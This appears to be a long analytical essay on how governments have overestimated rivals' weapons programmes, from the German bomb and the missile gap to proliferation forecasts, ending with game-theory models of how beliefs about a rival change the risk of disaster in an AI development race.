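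Rotblat's account is one man's recollection, published forty years later, and he was judging colleagues who had made a different choice from his own. *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) reports that his papers are inconsistent with parts of it. Brown calls his departure far more complicated than the story he told. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, summarises Brown's argument that Rotblat was partly pushed out. Groves was quarrelling with the British over French scientists who wanted to return to Paris, where their former chief was a known communist. James Chadwick, who led the British team, could simplify matters by removing members who were not British, and Rotblat had kept his Polish citizenship. Rotblat's objections could have been sincere even if his departure was also convenient.

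Some of Rotblat's colleagues may not have known that there was no German bomb. Groves's biographer, Stan Norris, wrote in a comment on Wellerstein's article that Groves tried to limit the news to keep them working. The New York Review of Books reports that security officials threatened Rotblat with arrest if he told colleagues why he was leaving. But ignorance cannot explain why the work continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945. In July, Szilard and about 70 other scientists signed a petition asking that the United States use the bomb only if Japan had refused to surrender, and that Truman make the decision himself. They were trying to control how the government used the bomb, not to stop the project.

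### More missiles after the estimate fell

The missile build-up also continued after the estimate of the threat fell. In January 1961 the outgoing Eisenhower administration planned to have 540 Minuteman missiles by mid-1964, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VIII*. Minuteman was a new ICBM that crews could launch quickly from hardened underground silos. Eisenhower had also authorised 19 submarines to carry Polaris missiles.

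Roswell Gilpatric, Kennedy's deputy secretary of defense, told WGBH that he and McNamara concluded by February or March 1961 that the missile gap was in America's favour. Yet on 20 February McNamara recommended delivering Polaris submarines sooner and doubling the capacity to produce Minutemen. That September he proposed a force of 1,000 Minuteman and 656 Polaris missiles, which was fewer than the armed services wanted.

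| Missiles | Mid-1961 | McNamara's plan for mid-1967 | The services' proposals for mid-1967 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas and Titan | 42 | 231 | 249 |
| Minuteman | 0 | 1,000 | 2,600 |
| Polaris | 80 | 656 | 720 |
| Total | 122 | 1,887 | 3,569 |

The copy of the proposal in the National Security Archive's *Recommended Long Range Nuclear Delivery Forces* (1961) is dated 23 September, two days after the intelligence agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. But McNamara had already sent out a version on 29 August, which LeMay (1961) objected to in *Memorandum from Gen. LeMay to SAFS, September 18*. The September text still gave the Soviet Union 25 to 50 launchers, so McNamara had apparently not yet taken the new estimate into account.

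The lower figure might not have changed his mind, because he was planning for the Soviet force of 1965 and 1967. He wrote that the Soviet build-up was "not a crash program", but that its future size depended on decisions Soviet leaders might not have made yet. He expected 200 to 400 Soviet ICBMs in mid-1964. His target list for 1967 allowed for 400 to 1,100 Soviet missile sites protected against attack, though he had no evidence that the Soviet Union was protecting any.

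The target list was long because McNamara wanted to be able to respond to a Soviet attack by striking the remaining Soviet bombers and missiles, while holding enough weapons in reserve to destroy Soviet cities. Unlike a force meant only to destroy cities, a force meant to destroy missiles has to grow with the number of missiles it might face, so a high forecast of the Soviet force still led to a large American one.

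McNamara's memorandum also contains an argument for waiting. He was confident that the United States would notice a larger Soviet build-up in time to respond. Factories would soon be able to make more than 60 Minutemen a month, and newly ordered missiles would be operational in about 26 months. The government could therefore have ordered fewer missiles at first and added more if the Soviet force grew. The Bureau of the Budget and Carl Kaysen, a White House adviser, argued unsuccessfully for some cuts to the missile programme.

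### Why stopping was so difficult

Money already spent affected the Manhattan Project and the Minuteman programme differently. Suppose a government has spent $1.8 billion on a bomb that will cost $2 billion. It cannot recover that money, so it should ask whether the bomb is worth another $200 million. It might reasonably finish the project even if it should never have started it. By late 1944 the Manhattan Project had built most of its huge plants, so finishing was cheap compared with starting again. In 1961 most of the Minuteman missiles had yet to be built. Still, earlier decisions accounted for more than three-quarters of the $8.9 billion that McNamara requested for long-range nuclear forces in the 1963 budget, which left less room to change course than the size of the budget suggests.

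New purposes probably mattered more. Once Germany was no longer a concern, the war with Japan gave officials a reason to finish the bomb that did not depend on any rival's programme. If Rotblat remembered Groves's remark correctly, Groves had the Soviet Union in mind months before the Alsos mission found that Germany was not close to a bomb, so correcting the estimate of German progress removed only one of the reasons for the work. In 1961 McNamara justified the missiles by the need to limit damage in a war, protect allies and guard against future Soviet decisions, all of which applied whether or not the Soviet Union was ahead.

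The Air Force influenced the number of Minuteman missiles even though it didn't get as many as it wanted, because its demands made 1,000 look moderate. Gilpatric told WGBH that the Air Force first wanted several thousand, then came down to 2,000, and that months of argument ended with a recommendation of 1,000. He thought the service was afraid of falling behind the Navy, which already had Polaris. Air Force officers won over the secretary of labor when he visited missile sites to settle some strikes. He went straight to Kennedy to argue their case, but Kennedy ignored him.

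Crash programmes also continued because work tends to go on unless someone decides to stop it. Lemnitzer (1961), in *Memorandum from Gen. Lemnitzer to McNamara, August 7*, stressed the need to keep a production base so that the Minuteman force could expand quickly. Production lines are useful in an emergency, but they also give manufacturers and officers a reason to want more orders. The scientists' wish to see the bomb tested had a similar effect, though no money was at stake. Belfield thinks it is probably harder to stop a crash programme than to avoid starting one, but President Nixon showed that stopping is possible when he ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969.

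### The Gilpatric speech

On 21 October 1961 Gilpatric told a meeting of businessmen in Hot Springs, Virginia, that the United States was stronger than the Soviet Union. In the excerpts in Time's *Our Real Strength*, he cited 600 heavy bombers and said American forces could do at least as much damage after a Soviet surprise attack as the Soviet Union could by striking first. He also announced faster deliveries of Polaris submarines and more factory capacity for Minuteman. Realtime1960s' *Kennedy Spokesman* quotes him as saying the Iron Curtain was "not so impenetrable" that Americans had to believe the Kremlin's boasts.

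Kennedy read the speech in advance, his national security adviser wrote parts of it, and the secretary of state made changes. Gilpatric told WGBH that it was meant to convince Soviet leaders that the United States would meet any threat to Berlin. He said it was also meant to persuade NATO allies to build up their conventional forces, so that the alliance could respond to a small attack without nuclear weapons. According to Gilpatric, the speech made his talks with the British, Italian and West German defence ministers easier.

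Ellsberg, who had influenced the speech, came to think it was a mistake. As Belfield summarises his argument, the speech humiliated Khrushchev during a Communist Party congress, only four days after he had withdrawn his deadline for a German peace treaty. On this view, the Soviet Union responded at once with two nuclear tests, including the largest explosion in history on 30 October. Soviet leaders may also have concluded that Kennedy was reckless and uninterested in agreements, which may have contributed to the Cuban missile crisis a year later.

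The point about the tests is weak, because Khrushchev had announced the giant explosion on 17 October, before Gilpatric spoke. The link to Cuba is more plausible but hard to prove. Khrushchev already knew how few ICBMs he had, and he would have had a reason to put shorter-range missiles within reach of the United States even if Gilpatric had said nothing. The speech deprived him of the benefit of the bluff. Bird and Bird see that as an advantage, because it weakened the Soviet position just as the Berlin crisis was nearing its peak. But a leader who can no longer bluff may look for real missiles instead, and placing them in Cuba was a quick way to bring the United States within range.

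The disclosure was also less sudden than the argument implies. McNamara had embarrassed the White House in February by telling reporters that there was no missile gap, and newspapers had printed the lower estimate in September. The speech added an official, public declaration of American superiority and the news that the American force was still growing. The news of growth may have worried Soviet planners more, since it meant their position would get worse.

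### Did the errors bring the weapons forward?

Belfield guesses that the race against Germany brought the atomic bomb forward by perhaps a decade and the missile gap brought ICBMs forward by around five years. For the first guess, Belfield assumes that the United States would not have made such an effort without the scientists' campaign, and that it would have struggled to justify the cost in peacetime. Belfield also assumes that the Soviet Union could not have built its own bomb by 1949 without the secrets it stole from the Manhattan Project.

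The American bomb could have come a decade later, but only if work had both started late and gone slowly. The United States took three years to get from full-scale approval in 1942 to the Trinity test. Britain decided to build a bomb in January 1947 and tested one in October 1952, helped by what its scientists had learned at Los Alamos. If the United States had started in 1946 and taken six to eight years, it would have had a bomb between 1952 and 1954, seven to nine years later than it did. A worsening Cold War could have shortened the delay by prompting another crash programme. Belfield suggests that international control might have been easier after Stalin's death in March 1953, but presents this as conjecture.

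Better intelligence could not have produced all of that delay. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists accepts that American scientists were right to push for the bomb in 1942, given what they knew. The Allies did not have convincing evidence that Germany had given up on building one until late 1944, less than eight months before the Trinity test.

The guess that the scare saved five years on ICBMs is less convincing. Belfield's timeline includes a failed American missile test on 11 June 1957, before the first successful Soviet test and five months before the Gaither Report. The United States was therefore already developing an ICBM when the missile gap scare began, and it deployed its first unit in 1959. If the guess were right, that deployment would have had to wait until 1964 without the scare. The scare more likely increased the number of missiles and the speed of deployment, especially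 for Minuteman, whose development the government approved in early 1958. Even then, McNamara had stopped believing in the gap by the time he decided to go from 540 missiles to 1,000.

Waiting for the Soviet Union to deploy first would also have been risky. By mid-1963 it had nearly as many launchers as the intelligence agencies thought it would need to severely damage the American bomber bases. If the United States had seen that there were only four launchers in 1961 and assumed that the number would stay low, it would have had about two years to protect its bombers or put enough missiles at sea.

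## How often rivals are overestimated

An official who receives an alarming estimate of a rival's progress needs to know how such estimates have usually turned out. The German bomb and the missile gap can't show how often governments overestimate their rivals, because both cases are famous for estimates that were badly wrong.

### Belfield's warning

The warning in *Are you really in a race?* also applies to people who worry about the dangers of advanced AI, because they could end up calling for a race to AGI even though they fear one. Szilard kept the idea of a chain reaction secret for years before he campaigned for a bomb, and Ellsberg wrote an essay against nuclear weapons as a schoolboy in 1944. Both changed course when they became convinced that a totalitarian enemy was ahead.

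Belfield thinks AI experts might one day believe in an "AGI gap", meaning that an opponent has more than a 10 per cent chance of building AGI first. They would then demand a crash programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Ten per cent is a low threshold, but the stag hunt shows that people who regard coming second as a catastrophe could reasonably act on it.

The essay also compares the mood at RAND in the late 1950s with that among people working on AI risk. Ellsberg worked seventy-hour weeks in his first summer at RAND. He and a colleague, both in their twenties, turned down a generous pension plan because neither expected to live long enough to collect it. Belfield had heard the same remark about pensions from people worried about AI. A shared sense of urgency doesn't make a fear false, but RAND's analysts had all read the same secret estimates, so their agreement was weaker evidence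 than it must have seemed.

One of Belfield's three lessons is to be highly confident that a rival has a crash programme before calling for one. Another is to be careful when officials stress secrecy, which can hide doubts and flatter the people given access. Ellsberg wrote that his security clearances had been his "undoing".

The third lesson is that experts should not give up their power too easily. A reader objected that the atomic scientists had used their power very effectively, but for the wrong goal. Belfield replied that scientists can decline to campaign for a race and can leave once they learn there isn't one. In 1949 Oppenheimer, Conant, Fermi and the physicist Hans Bethe strongly opposed a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb, but the government overruled them and they kept working on it. Ellsberg thought the only person who left was his father, who designed factories.

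### Chosen cases and hindsight

Another reader complained that both main cases point the same way. The essay only briefly mentions the underestimate of the first Soviet bomb and the battleship race of the early 1900s, in which assessments of rivals may have been accurate. Neither case affects its conclusions. Belfield conceded that the essay could not establish a pattern. It did not define the full set of races, could be accused of choosing cases by their outcome, and relied mainly on two books. Belfield had wanted to give a machine-learning researcher who knew little history a reason to ask whether a race was real.

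That is a fair reason to ask the question, since asking takes little effort, but it doesn't help answer it. If nine alarms in ten were false, an official would be right to doubt the next one before seeing any evidence. If only half were false, the official should check the evidence but would have no reason to presume the alarm true or false.

A third reader thought the essay relied on hindsight. The reader argued that the Soviet Union did seem about to dominate rocketry after Sputnik, and that a Nazi monopoly on the bomb would have been so terrible that it was right to race given what people knew. Belfield largely agreed, and called the actions of 1939 to 1942 and of about 1957 to 1959 defensible. The essay's remaining argument is that accurate information would have been very valuable at those moments, and that the build-up continued after the information arrived.

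The hindsight objection also counts against the first lesson. In 1942 nobody in Washington could have been highly confident that Germany had a crash programme, or that it had none. A government that waited for such confidence would have waited until late 1944, which would have been too late if Germany had been racing. The required level of confidence has to depend on how much harm a mistake would do in each direction.

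### Rivals who arrived early

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. According to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*, US intelligence agencies had thought the most likely date was 1953. Groves had predicted it would take the Soviets twenty years, and President Truman thought they would never manage it.

Houghton's history of atomic intelligence attributes much of this to a low opinion of Soviet science, whereas American physicists had been in awe of German science. Houghton's later book, *The Nuclear Spies*, stresses organisation instead. According to Jackson's summary in *Book Review Roundtable*, the effort against Germany succeeded because Groves controlled all of it, while the effort against the Soviet Union failed because nobody had the same control.

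Organisation alone is not a convincing explanation. Groves ran the successful effort and then made one of the worst forecasts about the Soviet Union, so putting him in charge again might have made the official estimate worse. A central office can collect evidence more efficiently, but it may not look hard for it if its head is sure the rival is backward.

The estimators had also missed how much spies in the Manhattan Project were helping the Soviet Union. One spy was Klaus Fuchs, a colleague of Peierls who had gone on to Los Alamos. American officials learned what he had given away only after the Soviet test. Until then they could reasonably suppose that Soviet scientists had to solve every problem themselves, which would have taken longer.

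A few years after the missile gap, American estimates of Soviet missiles became too low. In 1974 the nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter disputed the common belief that the Pentagon always exaggerated. He compared the forecasts that secretaries of defense had given Congress since the early 1960s with the forces the Soviet Union later built. He concluded that the forecasts of missile numbers had repeatedly been too low because officials kept expecting the Soviet build-up to level off.

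Critics replied that Wohlstetter had begun his comparison just after the missile gap, which excluded the largest overestimate of the period. They also said that a count of missiles left out other weapons, such as Soviet missile defences, whose progress Americans had overstated. A low forecast did not always lead to a small American force, because McNamara's target list also included Soviet sites that might never be built.

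Latham's later study, *Politicization of Intelligence Reporting*, covers the whole period, so it avoids the argument about where to start. It compares about 300 American estimates of Soviet long-range bombers, ICBMs and submarine missiles with figures that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists and an American environmental group compiled after the Cold War. The ICBM estimates were far too high under Eisenhower and significantly too low under Johnson. They caught up with the actual numbers in Nixon's first years, then became much too high and mostly stayed too high until the end of the Cold War.

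Wohlstetter was therefore right about the 1960s, but by the time he published, the estimates had apparently become too high again. An article for the Wilson Center traces the dispute over the estimates from the Johnson years to 1976, when Team B attacked them as too mild, although the ICBM figures in Latham's data were already too high.

### Three more false alarms

The Soviet Union made a similar mistake about American biological weapons. In 1972, three years after Nixon ended the American programme, both countries signed a treaty banning such weapons. Belfield writes that Soviet leaders thought the United States was ahead in genetics and assumed it would cheat. They then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

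This looks like mirror-imaging, since a government that was ready to cheat expected its rival to do the same. But Belfield says only that the belief was part of the reason. A large group of Soviet officials and institutes also stood to lose if their programme closed, so they had an interest in believing in an American one. A reader of Belfield's essay adds that Japan supposedly started its biological weapons programme before the Second World War because Western authors were writing about the danger of such weapons and the need to ban them, which the Japanese took to mean that Western countries already had them.

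In 1982 Japan's trade ministry began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build computers that would reason logically and carry out many operations at once. Americans and Britons feared that Japan would overtake them in computing, as it had in consumer electronics. In 1983 the US military's research agency started its Strategic Computing Initiative, and Britain started the Alvey Programme. The Japanese project ended in 1992 with working prototypes that had little commercial use, partly because ordinary computers had improved quickly.

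In this case, foreign observers treated an ambitious research goal that Japan had announced as a likely result, rather than imagining a hidden programme. The mistake was much less harmful, because the American and British programmes funded research that had some value whatever Japan achieved.

Before the 2003 invasion, American intelligence judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Inspectors later found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. Latham describes the usual accusation that the CIA, without credible sources inside the Iraqi government, made confident claims to please a president who favoured war. If the claims had been meant only to persuade the public, the secret reports should have been more careful. An official inquiry found that the reports for the president alone were even more alarmist. This suggests the agency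 believed its claims, or at least thought the president wanted to hear them.

Western intelligence agencies had earlier underestimated Iraq. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found a nuclear programme much larger than the agencies had known about. Analysts then had good reason not to trust an absence of evidence there again, but by 2003 the programme no longer existed.

### Counting the errors

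The best systematic evidence is about nuclear weapons. US agencies have estimated the nuclear plans of dozens of countries, and historians now know roughly what most of those countries did.

For a bias towards overestimates, scholars most often cite *Misestimation* (2014), by the political scientists Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount, which looks at American estimates country by country. *Misunderestimation* (2006), a conference paper with the same subtitle, covers 16 of the 25 states thought to have tried to develop nuclear weapons. It concludes that the United States overestimated their programmes much more often than it underestimated them or got them right. Koch, in *Weapons grade*, reports a count Montgomery gave in 2010. Of 16 countries, from Germany in the 1940s to Iraq in the 1990s, the United States had overestimated nine, including Libya, North Korea and Iran.

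Montgomery blames government policy for many of the errors. In the 1990s, when the United States was talking to North Korea, US analysts thought North Korea was on course for a few plutonium bombs. As relations worsened in the early 2000s, they warned of a second programme, to enrich uranium with centrifuges, a warning Montgomery thought dubious.

Later evidence made North Korea a poor example of a phantom programme. In November 2010, a few months after Montgomery presented the count, North Korea showed visiting American scientists a modern enrichment plant that it said held 2,000 centrifuges. The plant doesn't prove that analysts' warnings in 2002 were accurate at the time. The count covers only 16 countries, so reclassifying one or two would noticeably change the result.

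In *Predicting Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2020), Schneider examined twelve declassified American assessments, written between 1957 and 1991, of how nuclear weapons would spread worldwide. He treated a statement as a prediction if it said a country "will" or was likely to build a bomb, but not if it said "might" or "could". Eight of the twelve assessments strongly overestimated the number of countries that would seek or acquire nuclear weapons, usually within ten years. Three slightly underestimated it, and in one the errors cancelled out. Schneider reports that Brookings' *Predicting Proliferation*, a survey of forecasts by officials and outside experts, also found that overestimation was the norm.

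Some forecasts may have looked too high only because they prompted action that stopped them from coming true. If a warning that ten countries will build bombs leads the United States to stop eight of them, the warning was not mistaken. Schneider allowed for this and still found that most of the assessments were too high. He also thinks the alarm did some good. After India's nuclear test in 1974, Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, called further spread "probably inevitable". American officials then brought the main nuclear exporters together to agree on common rules for their sales.

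In *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021), Miller collected nearly 200 individual statements from the US National Intelligence Estimates of 1957 to 1966 and found that almost 80 per cent were correct. The *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”* gives success rates for each kind of prediction, which readers can use to calculate the number of errors in each direction.

| Period | Said a country would seek or build a bomb | Wrong | Said it would not | Wrong |
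|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957–58 | 32 | 18 | 11 | 4 |
| 1960–66 | 51 | 8 | 105 | 13 |

In the 1950s false alarms outnumbered missed programmes by more than four to one. In the 1960s both kinds of error were rarer relative to the number of predictions, and missed programmes slightly outnumbered false alarms. Schneider's count shows the same change, since all three of his slight underestimates come from the 1960s.

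The improvement came mostly from estimates of countries that analysts had wrongly suspected at least twice in the 1950s: Belgium, Canada, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden and West Germany. Miller concludes that the agencies learned from their early failures. His appendix tests other explanations. Kennedy paid more attention to the spread of nuclear weapons, but accuracy had already risen by 1960, before he took office. Satellites photographed China, India and Israel, not the European allies and Japan, where the estimates improved most. Analysts had not protected themselves with vaguer language either, because the share of statements too vague to test had fallen slightly since the 1950s.

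The analysts' reasoning had also improved, at least about West Germany, as they began to consider why a country able to build a bomb might decide not to. In the 1950s the NIEs predicted that West Germany would want its own bomb or a share in a European one. From 1960 analysts recognised that West German leaders doubted American protection, but also that fear of the Soviet reaction and opposition at home would hold them back.

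### Why one count finds the opposite

Alex Bollfrass, a researcher on nuclear security, compared American, British and German intelligence on nuclear programmes during the Cold War. He reports in Good Authority that British and American estimates were correct well over 90 per cent of the time, and that since the 1960s underestimates have been ten times as common as overestimates. He regards Iraq in 2003 as a major exception. His conclusion seems to contradict Montgomery's and Schneider's.

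The studies disagree partly because they count different things. Suppose 20 countries could build a bomb and three of them will, but analysts predict that eight will, including two of the three.

- Someone who compares totals finds eight predicted bombs and three real ones, a strong overestimate.
- Someone who checks each country finds six false alarms, one missed programme and 13 correct answers, so the analysts were right 65 per cent of the time.
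- Someone who looks only at the three countries that built bombs finds one underestimate and no overestimates.

If the analysts also reported correctly which of the 20 countries had a bomb at the time, their score would rise to 33 correct answers out of 40. Schneider points out that Bollfrass's study includes judgements about past and current activities as well as forecasts. Such judgements are often easier than forecasts, which would help to explain the high success rate.

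The mixture could also affect the direction of the errors. Forecasters asking whether a country will decide to build a bomb can easily imagine a decision that never comes, while analysts tracking an existing secret programme are more likely to overlook part of it. Bollfrass's examples are of the second kind. American and British intelligence watched the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan buy equipment abroad and still underestimated Pakistan's progress. In 1962 the CIA gave no early warning that the Soviet Union was sending missiles to Cuba, although it found them before they were ready to fire.

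This explanation probably does not account for a ratio of ten to one. Miller's figures for the 1960s also show more missed programmes than false alarms, but only by 13 to 8. The two researchers may also have used different criteria for counting an estimate as an error.

A more serious limit of all the counts is that most of the countries in them were American allies or smaller powers, and hardly any were in a race with the United States. Six of Miller's seven wrongly suspected countries were allies, and the seventh, Sweden, was neutral. American diplomats could talk to their governments, and overestimating Belgium's progress would not have led anyone to start a crash programme. The record on great-power rivals is much shorter, and it includes both overestimates and underestimates of the Soviet Union.

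### What pushes an estimate up or down

Schneider's explanation for the overestimates also fits the missile gap. Analysts who had no good evidence of what a country wanted to build inferred it from what the country could build. In 1985 a panel reviewing the agencies' failures found that their forecasts had relied on "straight-line projections" of how soon a country could make enough material for a bomb. These projections made a decision to build one look almost inevitable.

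That assumption had little historical support. Between 40 and 50 countries have had the industry and skills to develop nuclear weapons. About 35 took steps toward developing them, but only ten acquired an arsenal. Some governments left open for years whether they would build weapons, so even a spy in the cabinet could not have reported a decision. Schneider found that the tendency to overestimate disappeared when analysts had good evidence of intentions.

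Analysts who look mainly at equipment also overestimate how fast a programme is moving, because the machines a country has bought are easier to list than the problems its engineers will have running them. Compton and Urey made this mistake about Germany. But a country that can steal a working design or buy expertise avoids many of those problems, so analysts who expect the usual delays will underestimate it, as happened with the Soviet and Pakistani bomb programmes.

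Both prejudice and the wishes of the people who read an estimate can push it either way. Latham found that the estimates given to more hawkish presidents showed larger Soviet forces. He measured hawkishness partly by comparing the words in each president's earlier defence speeches with those of the most liberal and most conservative members of Congress. In his model, a president who already believes the threat is great takes an alarming report as a sign of a competent intelligence chief, so a chief who wants to keep the job has a reason to exaggerate. The effect was larger for forecasts than for estimates of current forces, which events could more easily disprove.

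The 300 estimates came from only seven presidencies, so the pattern could be partly chance. The largest errors came under Eisenhower, who doubted the missile gap, so they probably weren't made to please him. There is clearer evidence of pressure in the Vietnam War, where it led to an underestimate. Johnson's administration wanted to hear that American forces were wearing the enemy down. When a CIA analyst, Sam Adams, found captured documents that put the number of guerrillas in one province at ten times the official count, senior officials filed his memo in a folder marked "indefinite hold".

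Overconfidence is a separate problem from a tendency to overestimate or underestimate rivals. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) examines it using more than 60,000 probability judgements by nearly 2,000 military and civilian officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. Overconfident officials will be too sure of what they already expect, whether or not they expect a rival programme to exist.

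The likely direction of error therefore depends on what is being estimated. Forecasts that a rival will soon decide to build something have usually been too high when they rested mainly on the rival's ability to build it. An estimate of how far a rival has got with a secret project it has certainly begun may well be too low, especially if the rival can copy the leader's work.

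## What models and experiments say about beliefs and safety

The record of past estimates shows how often analysts misjudged a rival, but not how much danger their mistakes added. Researchers have studied that danger with models of simplified races, in which each side can go faster by taking fewer precautions. They work out what each side would do with different information about the other. The models assume preferences and probabilities that nobody has measured, so the exact percentages they produce matter less than whether the risk goes up or down, and why.

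### The basic race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model, since extended by other researchers, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *x*, its skill at the task, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its performance is *x* − *s*. Only the team with the highest performance builds the AI, which works as intended with probability equal to the winner's *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

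A team scores 1 if it wins safely and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team scores 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model leaves out teams that would rather have a disaster than see a rival win. Arthur Compton reportedly said he would prefer Nazi rule to a burning atmosphere, which implies an enmity below 1 even towards Hitler's Germany.

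Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. A higher μ makes skill matter more, because a team can gain at most 1 point of performance by dropping its precautions. If μ is 4, teams' skills will usually differ by more than 1 point, but if μ is 0.5, any team can overtake a fully careful rival by taking fewer precautions. Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own.

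### Three states of knowledge

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to this when they wrote, because developers knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. With two teams, an enmity of 0.8 and μ at 1, both choose a safety level of 0.625. If one team lowered its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning would rise by 0.01. Winning instead of losing is worth 0.8 × 0.625, or 0.5, so the expected gain is 0.005. The extra 0.01 risk of disaster applies only if the team wins, which happens half the time, so the expected loss is also 0.005. Neither team can do better by changing its choice, and the risk of disaster is 37.5 per cent.

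With five teams instead of two, the risk is 75 per cent. A team with no rivals would choose complete safety, but if it wrongly believed it had one rival, it would accept a 37.5 per cent risk. That last example is only an illustration, because the published models assume that teams' beliefs are correct.

In the second case, each team knows its own capability but not its rival's. Strong teams can take more precautions because they will probably win anyway. With two teams and an enmity of 0.8, a team with capability *x* chooses a safety level of *x*/1.8, up to a maximum of 1, so a team with a capability of 0.9 chooses 0.5.

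When each team knows both teams' capabilities, only the gap between them matters. A leader far enough ahead can be completely safe, but one with a close rival has to skimp on safety.

The table shows the overall risk of disaster for two teams with an enmity of 0.8, calculated from the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice*.

| Maximum capability (μ) | Teams know nothing | Teams know only their own capability | Teams know both capabilities |
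|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.5% | 63% | 59% |
| 2 | 0% | 27% | 35% |
| 3 | 0% | 12% | 24% |

The teams are safest when they know neither team's capability, because neither has a particular reason to take risks. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, a harm that comes from the spread of true information. But they find that when μ is 1, teams that know both capabilities are slightly safer than teams that know only their own.

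The order changes because what the teams know determines when the winner takes a large risk. If they know only their own capability, the winner does so only when it is weak, which means the other team is weak too. If they know both capabilities, the winner takes a large risk when the two are close, even if both are strong. Raising μ from 2 to 4 cuts the chance that both capabilities are below 0.5 from about 6 per cent to under 2 per cent, while the chance that they are within 0.5 of each other falls only from 44 to 23 per cent.

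A policy of keeping everyone ignorant would be hard to put into practice. Developers can't easily avoid learning how good their own systems are, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust an agreement would need.

### Getting the gap wrong

The effect a bad estimate can have is easiest to see in the case where both capabilities are known. Suppose the leader is ahead by *D* and chooses a safety level *S*. The laggard can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below *S* − *D*. Winning that way is worth almost *S* − *D* to the laggard, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*S*, so overtaking is worthwhile only if *eS* is greater than *D*.

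The leader can choose a safety level as high as *D*/*e* without tempting the laggard to overtake, or complete safety if *D*/*e* is 1 or more. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) also gives the laggard's choice, which is (1 − *e*)*D*/*e* when *D* is less than *e*. The two then perform equally, and the model counts the tie as a win for the leader.

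With an enmity of 0.8 and a gap of 0.6, the leader chooses a precaution level of 0.75, so the risk of disaster is 25 per cent. If the leader wrongly believes the gap is only 0.2, it chooses 0.25. It still wins, because the laggard could not catch up even by taking no precautions, but the risk triples to 75 per cent.

An underestimate can also be dangerous. Suppose the gap is 0.2, but both teams believe it is 0.6. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.75 and the laggard chooses 0.15, which would leave them level if the gap were 0.6. Because the gap is smaller, the laggard wins, and the risk is 85 per cent. If both teams had known the true gap, the leader would have won with a risk of 75 per cent.

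The effect of an underestimate also depends on what the laggard knows. The table adds two cases in which only the leader is wrong about the gap.

| True gap | What the teams believe | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Winner | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Both are right | 0.75 | 0.15 | Leader | 25% |
| 0.6 | Leader thinks the gap is 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.15 | Leader | 75% |
| 0.2 | Both are right | 0.25 | 0.05 | Leader | 75% |
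| 0.2 | Both think the gap is 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.15 | Laggard | 85% |
| 0.2 | Leader thinks it is 0.6; laggard knows the gap and the leader's mistake | 0.75 | Just under 0.55 | Laggard | About 45% |
| 0.2 | Leader thinks it is 0.6; laggard knows the gap but not the leader's mistake | 0.75 | 0.05 | Laggard | 95% |

A laggard that knows the leader is complacent can beat the leader without hurrying much, so the risk of disaster is lower than if both teams had known the truth. If the laggard instead expects the leader to race hard, it drops nearly all its precautions and wins by far more than it needs to. An underestimate can therefore raise or lower the risk of disaster, while the overestimate in the second row can only raise it.

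American scientists in 1942 made a bigger mistake than the leader in that row, because they believed they were behind. In this model, a team that is actually 0.8 ahead can be completely safe. If it thinks it is 0.2 behind, it chooses the laggard's safety level of 0.05 and wins with a 95 per cent risk of disaster. These figures don't estimate the danger of the Manhattan Project, whose scientists could not trade safety for speed so directly. A gap of 0.6 also has no equivalent in months, so nobody can put the measured gaps between real AI developers straight into the formula.

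The leader's choice also depends on its estimate of the laggard's intentions. Both teams have the same enmity in the model, but the leader's limit of *D*/*e* comes from the laggard's temptation to overtake, which depends on how much the laggard fears losing. With a gap of 0.6, the leader can be completely safe if the laggard's enmity is 0.6 or less. If the leader wrongly puts that enmity at 0.8, it accepts a 25 per cent risk even though it has measured the gap correctly.

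### When the better performer can lose

In the basic model, the team with the higher performance always wins, even if its lead is tiny. Real research also depends on luck, so Emery-Xu and colleagues add a decisiveness parameter, *m*, which sets how strongly a lead in performance raises the chance of winning. If a state leads by *d*, its chance of winning a two-state race is 1/(1 + exp(−*md*)). With a lead of 0.2, that chance is 55 per cent when *m* is 1, 73 per cent when *m* is 5 and 98 per cent when *m* is 20.

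Greater decisiveness usually makes the race more dangerous, because cutting corners is then more likely to change the result. Decisiveness also affects whether states should reveal their capabilities. Revealing them can calm a race or make it worse, depending on what the states learn.

The basic model, which is the same as a perfectly decisive race, shows both effects. With an enmity of 0.8, a leader with a capability of 0.9 chooses a safety level of 0.5 if it doesn't know its rival's capability, so the risk is 50 per cent. If it then learns that the rival's capability is 0.3, the gap is 0.6, so it raises its safety level to 0.75 and the risk falls to 25 per cent. If it learns instead that the rival's capability is 0.7, the gap is 0.2 and the risk rises to 75 per cent.

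The calming effect is stronger overall in a less decisive race. As decisiveness falls, states that know they are close gain less from cutting corners and become much more careful, while states that don't know their rival's capability respond more slowly. In one simulation, with an enmity of 0.9 and μ at 1.44, revealing capabilities lowers the risk when *m* is below about 6 and raises it when *m* is higher.

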